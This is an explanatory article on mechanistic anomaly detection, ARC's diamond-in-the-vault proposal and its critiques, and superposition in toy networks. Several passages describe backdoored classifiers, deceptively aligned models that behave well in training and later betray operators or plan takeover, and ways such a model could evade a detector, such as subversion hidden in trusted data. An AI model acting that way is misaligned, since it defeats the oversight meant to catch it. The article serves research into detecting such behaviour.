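# Mechanistic anomaly detection and superposition in neural networks

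## What the detector looks for and how networks store features

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed safety technique for neural networks. A detector flags inputs on which a model reaches its output by a different internal process than it uses on trusted data, without anyone having to understand either process. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, published the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which later papers cite. The proposal grew out of an older ARC problem called "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). Networks also appear to store information through superposition, in which they represent more properties of their input than they have dimensions by letting the properties overlap. This overlap makes a network's internals hard to read, which matters because the detector has to work from them.

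### Why examine reasons as well as outputs

Most checks on a model examine its outputs. Developers run test questions, pay people to provoke bad answers, and retrain the model on whatever turns up. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, that such tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one. A classifier trained on examples of bad behaviour has a related weakness, because there are no examples of a failure that nobody foresaw. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Mark Xu, who developed mechanistic anomaly detection at ARC with Paul Christiano, described its goal as detecting bad behaviour "without having to know exactly what it looks like". Such a detector needs only examples of normal operation.

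A correct output can also mislead. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that may answer "airplane" either because the picture has the visual features of an airplane or because someone trained it to give that answer whenever a checkerboard pattern appears. If the picture shows an airplane, the label is right either way, and only the reason for it differs. ARC's example is a camera feed that shows a diamond in its vault, either because the diamond is there or because a thief has tampered with the camera.

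The checkerboard classifier has a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone planted in the model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, in this case the checkerboard pattern. Research on detectors often uses backdoors because models that deceive people spontaneously are hard to obtain. Researchers can plant a backdoor in an afternoon, even in a tiny network, and then know exactly which inputs trigger it. ARC recommended backdoors as a test case for these reasons, but conceded that they are more artificial than the distinctions it ultimately cares about. Success in detecting backdoors is therefore indirect evidence about how well a detector would catch failures that nobody planted.

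### Unusual inputs and unusual processing

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for inputs that a model processes in an unusual way, while ordinary anomaly detection looks for inputs that are themselves unusual. An input can be unusual without being processed unusually, and vice versa.

An experiment with language models includes both cases. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of a group of "Alice-like" names, and to apply a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a "Bob-like" name. The trusted set, the inputs on which the model is believed to behave well and for the right reasons, held only easy questions with Alice-like names. A hard question with an Alice-like name is therefore unusual, because it is more difficult than anything in that set, but the model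 is trained to answer it in the usual way. Replacing the Alice-like name in an easy question with a Bob-like one hardly changes the text, but it changes how the model arrives at its answer. That answer may still be correct, since the faulty rule sometimes agrees with the truth.

A filter that compared only the inputs would tend to flag the hard question and pass the easy one, when it should do the opposite. Looking inside the network is meant to correct this, but a hard question may also produce unfamiliar activations simply because it is hard. Much of the detector's success depends on finding a measurement that responds to the change of process and ignores the change of difficulty.

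### The procedure

Detectors differ considerably in their mathematics but follow much the same outline. Someone first assembles the trusted set. Only this step requires human judgement, and checking that the outputs are correct is not enough, because if the model produced them for the wrong reasons, the detector would learn to accept those reasons. Keenan and colleagues assume that the person running the detector has the trained model and the trusted set, but knows nothing about how the model was trained or what might be wrong with it.

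The detector then records information about the model's internals on every trusted input. The most common choice is activations, the vector of numbers that a layer of the network computes for one input. Johnston and colleagues also recorded how much the model's answer would change if they altered particular parts of the network. Keenan and colleagues measured whether small changes to the model's weights affect its behavior on a new input and on the trusted inputs together.

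The detector builds a description of normal operation from these records and scores each new input by its distance from that description. A simple version averages the trusted activations and computes a new activation's Mahalanobis distance from that average, which scales distance in each direction by how much the trusted activations vary there. A shift of a given size therefore raises the score more along a direction in which trusted activations vary little than along one in which they vary widely.

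The detector raises an alarm when an input's score exceeds a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more anomalies but also sends more normal inputs for review. Researchers usually report a detector's quality as its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. The AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random anomalous input above a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is convenient for comparing detectors but doesn't account for how rare anomalies are. If one input in ten thousand is anomalous and the threshold wrongly flags 1 per cent of normal inputs, reviewers receive about a hundred false alarms for each real case, even when the detector misses nothing.

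The right response to a flag depends on the setting. The operator can discard the output or have a person investigate the case. ARC suggested shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged input, but acknowledged that this may not be enough if a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if nobody can judge the input even after it is flagged. The stakes also affect what data the detector can learn from. Johnston and colleagues distinguish between online and offline settings. In the online setting, the detector has only the trusted set and must catch a failure the first time it happens. In the offline setting, it can also learn from a batch of unlabelled new inputs and improve over time.

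Mechanistic anomaly detection is related to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network computes its outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) divides that work into three steps: decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. An anomaly detector can skip the second step. If the parts that account for the model's answers on trusted data fail to account for a new answer, the detector can flag that answer, even if no one knows what the parts mean. Keenan and colleagues therefore envision using a detector to detect when an unusual mechanism is active, then using interpretability tools to examine it.

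It is less obvious that a detector can also skip decomposing activations. The Mahalanobis detector does skip this step, treating each activation as a plain list of numbers. How much it loses by doing so depends on how networks use those numbers.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this text mentions a dog". Researchers usually assume that the network represents each feature as a direction in activation space. The more strongly the property is present, the further the activation moves along that direction. When several features are present, their contributions add up. To read a feature, researchers project the activation onto the feature's direction. If the direction has length 1, this means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing the results.

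*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, argues that one direction per feature is a natural format for networks because most of their arithmetic is linear. But this describes networks only approximately. Barez and colleagues list cases in which networks represent things along curves or across several dimensions at once, and conclude that the one-direction description holds only in some settings.

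A feature is also different from a mechanism. A mechanism is a part of the network's computation, carried out by its weights, that produces a behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues stress that directions in activation space interact with the mechanisms but are not themselves the mechanisms. If we know which features are active on an input, we therefore know what a computation has to work with and what it has produced, but that is not enough to know the computation itself.

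When feature directions are perpendicular, a reading along one picks up nothing from the others. But a space has room for only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so a network that stores more features than that must let some of their directions overlap. This is called superposition. The false signal that one feature produces along another's direction is called interference.

### Five features in two dimensions

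Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn this arrangement in training. They generated synthetic data with known features, each of which was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list of feature values x into a shorter list h = Wx, then computed a reconstruction x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The columns of W are the feature directions, b is a list of learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training penalised the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

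With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how often they were active. When they were active nearly all the time, the network used its two dimensions for the two most important features and dropped the other three. When all five were equally important and each was active only 5 per cent of the time, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

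The interference depends on the angles between feature directions. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart as seen from the centre, and for directions of length 1 the overlap is the cosine of the angle, cos 72° ≈ 0.31. An input that contains only feature 1, at full strength, therefore also gives a reading of 0.31 for each of the two neighbouring features. The two far corners are 144 degrees away, and the ReLU turns their readings of cos 144° ≈ −0.81 into zero. A slightly negative b reduces the false readings of 0.31 but also weakens the true signal, and the trained networks compensate by lengthening the feature directions.

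No arrangement of five directions of length 1 in a plane can avoid overlap. For this arrangement, the squares of the overlaps over all ordered pairs add up to 7.5, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, that this is the lowest possible total.

The problem becomes serious when two features are active together. The table shows the readings before the ReLU, with b set to zero and the corners numbered in order around the pentagon.

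| Active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at full strength | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 at full strength | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 at strength 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The last two rows agree because their activations are the same point in the plane. Features 1 and 3 together produce the same activation as feature 2 at moderate strength, so no method that reads only this layer can distinguish the two cases on a single input.

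Such collisions are tolerable when features are rarely active. If each of the five features is active on 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, then two or more are active together on only about 2 per cent of inputs. If each were active half the time, the figure would be 81 per cent. Shi and colleagues analyse a smaller case, with two on-or-off features in a single dimension, each occurring independently with probability p. If the network stores the first feature and ignores the second, it makes an error whenever the second occurs, so it expects p errors per input. If it points the two in opposite directions, it makes errors only when both occur at once, but then it makes two, so the expected number is 2p². At p = 0.05, the expected numbers are 0.05 and 0.005. Sharing the dimension produces fewer errors on average whenever p is below one half.

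The ReLU is essential to this tradeoff. Elhage and colleagues note that a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions, because it cannot filter out small false signals.

Two dimensions leave unusually little room for features. The number of directions that are all nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a wide layer can hold many features with only slight overlap between any two. For ten thousand features in a thousand dimensions, a bound in Shi and colleagues' survey requires only that some pair overlap by at least 0.03. Small overlaps still add up when enough features are active together, so even in wide layers it matters that each feature is rarely active.

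Superposition can affect a network's computation as well as its storage of features. In another experiment by Elhage and colleagues, networks with 40 neurons learned to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs, and when the inputs were rare enough, the networks handled more of them than they had neurons.

### Neurons that respond to several things

Researchers first suspected superposition because many neurons, each a single entry in an activation, respond to several unrelated things. This is called polysemanticity. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that when the language model GPT-4 tried to write short explanations for some 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2, its explanations captured more than half of the variation in only 5,203 of them. People often treat polysemanticity as the same thing as superposition.

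Shi and colleagues give a counterexample in which two neurons store one feature each, and both feature directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere and rotating back recovers them fully. Mixed neurons can also arise by accident in networks with more than enough neurons for their features, if the random starting weights place several features on one neuron and training leaves them there. The essay on polysemanticity adds two other causes: a network may represent properties non-linearly, or it may memorise its data in a form that has no meaningful features.

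A rotation can undo the first kind of mixing but not superposition. The distinction also affects how sure we can be that large models have superposition. *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats the success of sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to pick out feature directions, as direct evidence of superposition. It argues that because they find more directions than the model has dimensions, the directions must overlap. Barez and colleagues call superposition in large language models "a hypothesis, not an established fact", because such methods can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Their caution seems justified, since the researcher decides in advance how many directions the second network has available. This doubt doesn't apply to the toy networks, because the experimenters chose their features.

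### What it means to solve superposition

Elhage and colleagues call a method a "solution to superposition" if it lets people list every feature in a model. They treat this as equivalent to being able to unfold an activation, which means rewriting it as the activation of a larger imaginary network with a separate neuron for each feature. A solution would therefore also let people tell which features are active on any input.

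Without superposition, the features would be easy to list. If each feature had its own neuron, one could go through the neurons. If the features were perpendicular but not aligned with the neurons, one could find a direction, remove it from the activations, and repeat. This second method fails for the pentagon because removing the direction of feature 1 flattens the plane to a line, on which the other four features overlap. Elhage and colleagues see two main ways forward, training networks that have no superposition or finding the overlapping directions afterwards, along with mixtures of the two. They expected both to be very difficult for large models.

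They wanted a complete list of features for safety reasons. The claim that a model will never deliberately deceive people is about everything in the model, so a partial list cannot support it, since the dangerous feature may be among those left out. A full list would also cover problems that nobody had thought to look for. Any model that represents the world will also represent deceit, so they expected even a safe model to have features for deception. They hoped to make subtler claims, for instance that these features play no part in certain computations.

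In the toy networks, features that often occur together tend to have perpendicular directions, so a narrow sample of inputs, such as a trusted set, can look almost free of interference. Elhage and colleagues warned against basing safety claims on such samples, because the claims have to hold across all the inputs a model may receive.

These difficulties suggest a stronger claim, that a mechanistic anomaly detector would have to solve superposition before it could work. Dependable detection would then have to wait until someone can list a network's features. If the claim is false, such detection may be possible even in networks whose features nobody can yet list.

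## The diamond in the vault: the original proposal

In November 2022, Paul Christiano of ARC proposed mechanistic anomaly detection. He asked for an explanation of why a network behaves as it does on trusted data, and for a way to check whether the same explanation covers its behaviour on a new input. He did not ask for a list of the network's features, and whether the approach requires separating them depends on what counts as an explanation and how the detector uses it.

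ARC's example has a diamond in a vault, a set of cameras, and a model that is excellent at predicting what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner uses the model to predict the footage for each possible plan for guarding the diamond, then picks a plan for which the diamond still appears in the vault at the end. A plan could pass this test because it keeps the diamond safe, because it feeds the cameras a false picture, or because a thief leaves a convincing fake behind. The predicted footage is the same in each case, so looking at it more carefully doesn't help. But a model that predicts this well probably has to keep track of the diamond too, and eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of extracting that information.

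The diamond stands for people. Mark Xu told Filan that ARC wants an AI to choose actions after which people look alive and well because they are, not because someone has hacked the sensors.

### A pattern that needs explaining

A diamond staying put on camera is a very particular pattern, in which millions of pixels have to come out right, different cameras have to show matching views, and the views have to stay the same from one frame to the next. One explanation for why a model predicts this pattern so often is that its developers trained it to match reality, where diamonds tend to stay put. Christiano called this the teleological explanation and set it aside, because the finished weights determine what the model does, however they came about. He wanted a mechanistic explanation, which starts from the weights and the range of inputs and traces how they produce the pattern.

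The explanation will differ between models. One model might represent objects, including the diamond, whose properties stay constant by default. Another might simulate physics in detail, so that the diamond's persistence follows from light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. ARC wanted something weaker than proof, and did not expect anyone to prove that such a simulation keeps diamonds in place.

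Suppose that, in the model that simulates physics, a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The footage doesn't change, but the explanation fails because it relied on the same atoms staying in place. If the thief tampers with the cameras instead, the explanation fails because the cameras no longer pick up light from the diamond. Christiano argued that it would fail even for a replica that matches the diamond atom for atom. The atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but the swap is an enormous disturbance that preserves their arrangement only because somebody engineered it to. He suspected that no theft could leave the diamond on camera for the normal reason, and he was willing to define "not stolen" as the diamond appearing on camera for that reason.

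### The formal version

The general version replaces the vault with a function. Let f(x) be a number that measures some property of the model's output on input x, for instance 1 if the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe and 0 if it doesn't. Let D be the trusted set and E[f] the average of f over D. For a new input x\*, the detector must determine how much of the deviation f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that make f vary across D, and how much comes from something new. For example, if the diamond appears safe in half of the trusted cases, E[f] is 0.5, and a new input on which it appears safe has a deviation of 0.5.

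The function can measure things other than diamonds. ARC suggested several behaviours of ordinary language models, such as writing a story in which a character gets a fact wrong. The model may do this because the model itself lacks the fact, or because it represents the character as lacking it.

Christiano also hoped to catch deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because doing so serves some other goal. His example is a video predictor that selects whatever output it expects to lead to the most paperclips. It predicts accurately in training because it has to do so to survive, but once deployed it gives deliberately wrong predictions to help a robot rebellion. Both behaviours use the same parts of the network, including its knowledge of the world. In training, however, the answers depend on what the model has worked out about the video, while after deployment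 they depend on what would be useful to say. The hope is that a detector can pick up this change.

### Heuristic arguments and causal scrubbing

All of this presupposes a precise notion of explanation, which ARC said it did not yet have. It named two candidates.

A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by treating things as unrelated until someone points out a connection. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), Eric Neyman gives the example of a small logic circuit, (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), where each input is independently 1 with probability 1/2. Each bracket is 1 with probability 1/4, so treating the brackets as unrelated gives an estimate of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 for the probability that the circuit outputs 1. The true probability is 1/8, because the output is 1 exactly when all three inputs are. The estimate is too low because both brackets use x₂. This shared input gives the brackets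 a covariance of 1/16, and adding that to the first estimate gives the correct answer.

ARC applies the idea to a network layer by layer. One method, covariance propagation, treats each layer's activations as normally distributed and uses the averages and covariances of one layer to estimate those of the next. More elaborate versions also track correlations among three or more activations. Replying to a comment on ARC's forum copy of the proposal, Christiano wrote that a heuristic argument has to include which activations are correlated and why that leads to good predictions, not just the claim that the model predicts well. Neyman expects that an explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network, and that an algorithm would read it.

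The other candidate was causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety group Redwood Research that some researchers think would let a detector avoid superposition altogether. To test an explanation of a network's behaviour, the researcher writes down which parts of the network matter and what information each part carries, then swaps activations between inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. For example, if one part of the vault model matters only because it registers whether the diamond has moved, its activations from any two nights when the diamond stayed in place should be interchangeable. Parts that supposedly don't matter can take their activations from random inputs. The less the swaps change the network's behaviour, the better the explanation. A detector could make the same swaps on a new input and raise an alarm if the output changes. ARC expected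 both candidates to run into similar difficulties and focused on heuristic arguments.

### The worst-case rule

A large network probably has many reasons for a single behaviour. ARC imagined a thousand different rules of thumb that could each account for images staying stable over time. Some reasons may be bad ones. Even if the trusted set contains no actual tampering, tampering may still have some small probability on data of that kind, so a full explanation of the model's predictions would include it. Nobody knows which reasons in the explanation are the bad ones, and ARC's rule is meant to work without that knowledge:

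1. Find an explanation for why the diamond so often appears safe on the trusted data.
2. Choose a tolerance, ε, that is larger than the share of those cases that bad reasons could account for.
3. Call a set of reasons "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted data.
4. For a new input on which the diamond appears safe, work out how much of the effect each plausibly good set explains, and take the lowest figure.

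Taking the lowest figure is the cautious choice. If the tolerance is right, one of the plausibly good sets is the complete set of good reasons, although nobody can tell which one. So if the least favourable set fully explains the new prediction, the good reasons must explain it too. If some plausibly good set explains none of it, the prediction may rest entirely on bad reasons, and the rule flags it.

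Suppose the diamond can appear safe for three reasons, only one of which operates at a time. In the trusted data, nobody tries to steal it with probability 0.90, guards stop a thief with probability 0.09, and someone tampers with the cameras with probability 0.01. With a tolerance of 0.02, a plausibly good set of reasons needs a total probability of at least 0.98. Only the full set (1.00) and the set that omits tampering (0.99) qualify. Both include the first two reasons, so new inputs of those kinds pass. But the set that omits tampering can't explain why the diamond appears safe when someone tampers with the cameras, so the rule correctly flags that input.

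With a tolerance of 0.10, the required total falls to 0.90, which quiet nights alone can reach. A set containing only quiet nights explains none of the effect when guards stop a thief, so the rule flags the guards' success as well, which is a false alarm. With a tolerance of 0.005, only the full set reaches the required 0.995, and because that set includes tampering, the rule fails to flag tampering. The table gives the lowest fraction of the effect that any plausibly good set explains, and the rule flags the cases where this fraction is zero.

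| Why the diamond appears safe | Probability on trusted data | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Guards stop a thief | 0.09 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In this simple setting, the rule flags a reason whenever its share of the trusted cases is no larger than the tolerance. The tolerance must therefore be at least the combined share of the bad reasons but smaller than the share of the rarest good one. Here anything from 0.01 up to just under 0.09 works, but in other cases there may be no suitable value. ARC gave the example of a behaviour with a billion equally important reasons and a tolerance of one in a billion. Each reason is then rare enough to look like tampering, so the rule would flag everything. ARC considered false alarms of this kind mild and manageable, since the operator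 could lower the tolerance or ask the AI for plans that work for roughly the same mix of reasons as before. Lowering the tolerance, however, requires correspondingly cleaner trusted data.

### Picking reasons like terms of a sum

The example works because one can drop tampering from the list of reasons without changing the others. ARC made this an explicit condition, requiring that choosing a set of reasons be like picking terms out of a sum. The logic circuit meets this condition because its total is 1/16 from the averages plus 1/16 from the shared input, and deleting the term for the shared input leaves the 1/16 from the averages.

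Without the condition, the rule is useless. If any grouping of cases could count as a "reason", then for any new input, someone could draw up a set that covers all the trusted data and leaves out only that input. The set would count as plausibly good and explain none of the effect, so the rule would flag every input. Someone could just as easily draw up a set that includes the input, so finding a set that explains it would prove nothing.

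This step of the proposal assumes clean separation. If a network represents "guards stop a thief" and "someone tampers" along directions that overlap like neighbouring corners of the pentagon, tampering raises the reading for the guards to 0.31, and the network's use of that reading contributes to the output. Deleting the term for tampering then leaves part of its effect attributed to the guards, so the lowest figure is no longer zero. In a worse case, two active features in the pentagon produce the same activation that a third, absent feature would produce on its own. An account based on that layer alone could then attribute the whole effect to the absent feature.

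However, the condition applies to reasons, and a reason need not be a feature. The terms of a heuristic argument can be correlations between raw activations, and nobody has to know which features produced them. ARC's rule requires the contributions of different mechanisms to be separable, which is a weaker demand than recovering every feature. It is hard to say how much weaker while the notion of explanation remains open. ARC admitted that real explanations would not divide as neatly as its example. The approaches it considered plausible for finding explanations began by learning features and then worked backwards through the model.

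### Good plans that nobody has tried before

The guards in the example avoided a false alarm with a share of 0.09. If the trusted data contained no attempted robberies, a clever defence would be as rare as tampering, and no tolerance could separate the two. ARC considered this a far more serious source of false alarms than a badly chosen tolerance, because people will often want an AI to do something new. In the comments, one reader pointed out that a cancer drug can't cure a patient "for the normal reason" if nothing has cured that cancer before. Christiano replied that the patient should *appear* healthy on camera for the normal reason, but need not *be* healthy for the normal reason.

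Xu made the same distinction when he and Filan imagined the devil challenging the AI to a game of chess for the diamond. Winning at chess is a new way to keep a diamond, but once the AI has won, the diamond shows up on camera in the old way. The detector should check only the step from the diamond to the camera. That step is hard to single out when nobody knows where the model represents the diamond.

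ARC suggested using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. In Xu's version, each sensor registers a diamond in half of the trusted cases. If the sensors were unrelated, both would register a diamond in a quarter of cases, but both do so in half, because a real diamond sets off both. The detector searches for reasons that explain this agreement. As before, it looks for the plausibly good set of reasons that explains as little as possible of the agreement on the new input, but the set must now also explain why each sensor individually registers a diamond there.

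Suppose a thief has tampered with both sensors. The detector can keep the links from tampering to the camera and from tampering to the plate, which explain each sensor's reading. It can leave out the link from tampering to the agreement between the readings, because joint tampering was so rare in training that the remaining links can explain, say, 99.9 per cent of the variation. The agreement on the new input is then unexplained, so the detector flags the input.

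Suppose the AI has stopped the thief with a new defence. To explain the individual readings, the set has to include the link from the defence to the diamond being safe. To explain the trusted data, it has to include the link from the diamond being safe to the sensors agreeing. Together, these links imply that the sensors agree, so the new plan passes.

Xu conceded that this sounds absurd, because the set of reasons must explain why the camera registers a diamond and why the plate does, but not why both do. The approach works only if the notion of explanation doesn't require the set to include every obvious logical consequence. ARC postponed the approach until it had settled how its explanations would work.

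David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, doubted that the line could be drawn. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025), a sequence of posts critiquing the whole programme, he imagined a thief who sends in a swarm of tiny robots and an AI that builds its own swarm to shoot them down. The diamond never leaves the vault, but it is hard to believe that any detector would classify this as the usual explanation and still classify tampering as unusual. Matolcsi feared that a thief with a slightly different drill might be enough to set off the alarm, while his colleagues expected false alarms only in more outlandish cases, and neither side could test its view without an algorithm.

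By then ARC had another idea, based on the inconsistent picture that half-finished tampering leaves. If we delete half of an honest AI's actions, the diamond may vanish, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. If the AI is tampering, deleting half of its actions may leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty vault. So a plan is suspect if some part of it, carried out alone, would make the sensors give inconsistent readings. Matolcsi thought the idea clever but found ways around it. The AI could hire people to do the tampering, and half of the hiring plan may produce no tampering. An honest AI could also fail the test. If a thief attacks the cameras, half of the AI's defence would leave half of the cameras showing false pictures. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution. An ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi considered false alarms among the biggest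 objections.

### A model that always schemes

Filan raised a different problem with Xu. Suppose a model checks every day whether it is day 50, when it plans to take over, and training ends on day 40. On day 50 the model runs the same check as always and acts on the result, so it isn't clear that anything about its reasoning is unusual.

Xu answered that any explanation of the model's good behaviour in training has to mention the check. The model never carries out its plan in training because the check always gives the same result, so that constant result is part of the explanation. On day 50 the result changes, the explanation no longer holds, and the detector raises an alarm without knowing what the model will do next. Christiano gave a more general version in ARC's discussion. Suppose a model considers on every input whether to tell the truth or betray its operators, and always settles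 on the truth on trusted data. An explanation could replace that deliberation with the fixed answer "tell the truth" and still account for everything in the trusted data. That explanation can't account for a lie, so the worst-case rule flags the lie.

The problem with this reply is that many harmless things, such as the year, are constant in training and change afterwards. Xu divided the problem into two cases. If new inputs come from the same source as the trusted data, the detector can flag everything it hasn't seen without raising many false alarms. With a million trusted examples, he reasoned, the false alarm rate should be around one in a million. If the world has changed since training, that limit no longer holds, and the detector has to distinguish harmless changes, such as a new year, from changes in intention.

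Matolcsi doubted that the distinction exists. He argued that a scheming model always does whatever will give it the most power in the long run. It cooperates in training and later betrays its operators for that same reason, so a broad description of its "usual reason" covers both. A narrow description would catch the betrayal but also flag many unusual, harmless inputs. The worst-case rule uses a narrow description, because it searches for the explanation that covers the new input least well. His objection therefore casts more doubt on whether the method can keep false alarms rare than on whether it can catch a scheming model.

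Matolcsi also pointed out that such a model may already have carried out small, unnoticed acts of subversion during training. If these acts make up a larger share of the trusted data than the tolerance allows, the rule will let later ones through, as it let tampering through at a tolerance of 0.005.

### Whether the idea could be wrong

Another commenter, Ramana Kumar, argued that the proposal was unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a model that "knows" the diamond is gone while the usual explanation for its prediction still applies, but Kumar argued that the usual explanation can't apply if the model "knows" this. Christiano replied in ARC's discussion that people can look for cases in which a model clearly uses two mechanisms and no heuristic argument distinguishes them. He added that the proposal could also fail because ARC might never find a workable notion of explanation, an efficient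 way to find explanations, or a way to limit the sets of reasons so that false alarms stay rare.

Christiano also offered a conjecture for others to attack. In every case he knew of where a computation could give the same output through two clearly distinct mechanisms, an efficient algorithm could determine which one had operated. One of his examples is an old test for prime numbers, which checks whether xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. They always do if n is prime, but they also do for rare composite numbers called Carmichael numbers, which pass by coincidence. A small change to the test distinguishes these numbers from primes.

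An algorithm of this kind may exist and still be hard to find. Christiano noted that someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that its two mechanisms were no longer visible in the code. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by Michael Winer, applies this concern to neural networks. Most cryptographers believe such scrambling is possible, and if a network's workings could be scrambled in the same way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it enters the weights.

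### Where the programme stands

Matolcsi worried most that nobody knew what any of the planned algorithms would look like. To avoid disputes about what counts as an anomaly, ARC often considered an easier problem with two models, one slow and trustworthy, the other fast and possibly deceptive. The detector has to flag when the fast model departs from what the slow one would do, without running the slow one. Matolcsi pictured the slow model as a search through every possible continuation of a chess game and the fast one as a strong neural network. The two often choose the same move, but he could not imagine how anyone would match the network's activations to steps of the search.

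Matolcsi also asked which facts an explanation can take as given. A language model learns from its data that "Obama" often follows "Barack", and nothing inside the network explains why. If that fact can be taken as given, then the fact that the model behaves well when asked to might be too. The explanation could then omit a plan by the model to betray its operators, and the detector would have nothing to check. ARC replied in 2026 that it now intends to explain everything a network computes and to take only facts about the data as given, the simpler the better. The fact about "Obama" is very simple, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts should not select it. This answer is clearer than the one ARC had in 2025, but ARC can't test it until it can explain networks in simpler settings.

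Most of ARC's recent work concerns those simpler settings. Neyman describes a training scheme in which a catastrophe detector C scores each output of a model M as 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't, and developers train M to minimise the average of C(M(x)). A model smarter than C could learn to fool it. ARC's intended remedy is mechanistic anomaly detection, which Neyman sketches in a footnote. An anomaly detector A would output 1 whenever C gives a 0 for an unusual reason, and developers would train M to minimise the average of max{C(M(x)), A(x)}. An output would then count as good only if it looked safe for the usual reason.

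ARC has concentrated on the scheme's other problem, which is that catastrophes may be too rare to find by trying random inputs. It wants to estimate a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as random sampling could in the same computing time. In 2025 it reported a method that it believed could do this for networks with random weights, and partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained. ARC has since opened a public contest to improve the method for random networks. Trained networks are harder because training fills them with structure, which an anomaly detector would need to take into account.

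ARC now gives mechanistic anomaly detection a lower priority. Winer lists it as an optional ingredient, one of five in ARC's plan, and says it is "mostly on the back burner". He writes that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that neither he nor, as far as he can tell, anyone else at ARC can spell out how it would work, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic. Christiano, who came back to ARC as executive director in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) that ARC has not developed the idea further because the main bottleneck is probably finding explanations at all. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete at about 10 per cent. In the discussion below the post, ARC acknowledges that it can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks.

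If ARC learns to make such estimates for trained networks, it may have less need for anomaly detection. It could estimate the probability that investigating an incident would uncover something terrible, and that probability should jump when a model starts trying to take over. This fails if the model can take over in a way that no investigation would uncover. To cover that case, ARC would still have to refer to the causes of the sensor readings, which is the problem it began with in the vault example.

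## A toy network that stores a memorised example among its features

ARC's proposal left open whether a detector has to separate a network's features. The argument that separation is necessary grew out of experiments on very small networks in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, by Henighan, Carter and colleagues at Anthropic (2023).

Henighan and colleagues wanted to know how networks memorise. A language model can recite long passages word for word. It could do this by giving each passage its own neuron, which would respond only to that passage and trigger the rest of it, but the model would soon run out of neurons. However, a model recites only one passage at a time, so these neurons would never have to be active together. Superposition works best in that situation, so the researchers suspected that networks use it to store memorised examples.

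### Polygons of examples

The experiments reused the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, in which h = Wx is the compressed input, but with 10,000 features and only two hidden dimensions. Each feature was active with probability 0.001, so a typical input had about 10 active features. Every input was scaled to length 1. Elhage and colleagues had used an unlimited supply of data, but these networks were trained on the same T examples in each of 50,000 updates.

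When T was small, the feature directions had no apparent pattern, but the compressed training examples lay at the corners of a regular polygon with T sides. The network was storing each whole example as if it were a feature.

It could do so because only about one pair of examples in a hundred shares an active feature, so nearly all pairs are perpendicular before compression, just as separate features are. A negative b can then zero out every corner except the right one. This gets harder as the corners move closer together. Neighbours overlap by 0.31 in a pentagon but by 0.98 in a polygon with 30 sides, and the network has to magnify the small difference that remains. Reconstructing T perpendicular examples perfectly requires vectors with a squared length of 1/(1 − cos(360°/T)), which is about 1.4 for five examples and 46 for thirty. In the trained networks, the vectors were longest at around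 30 examples and shorter beyond that.

When T was large, the network stored features instead. It placed five of them at the corners of a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. About 99.5 per cent of inputs contain none of those five features, and nearly all the rest contain exactly one.

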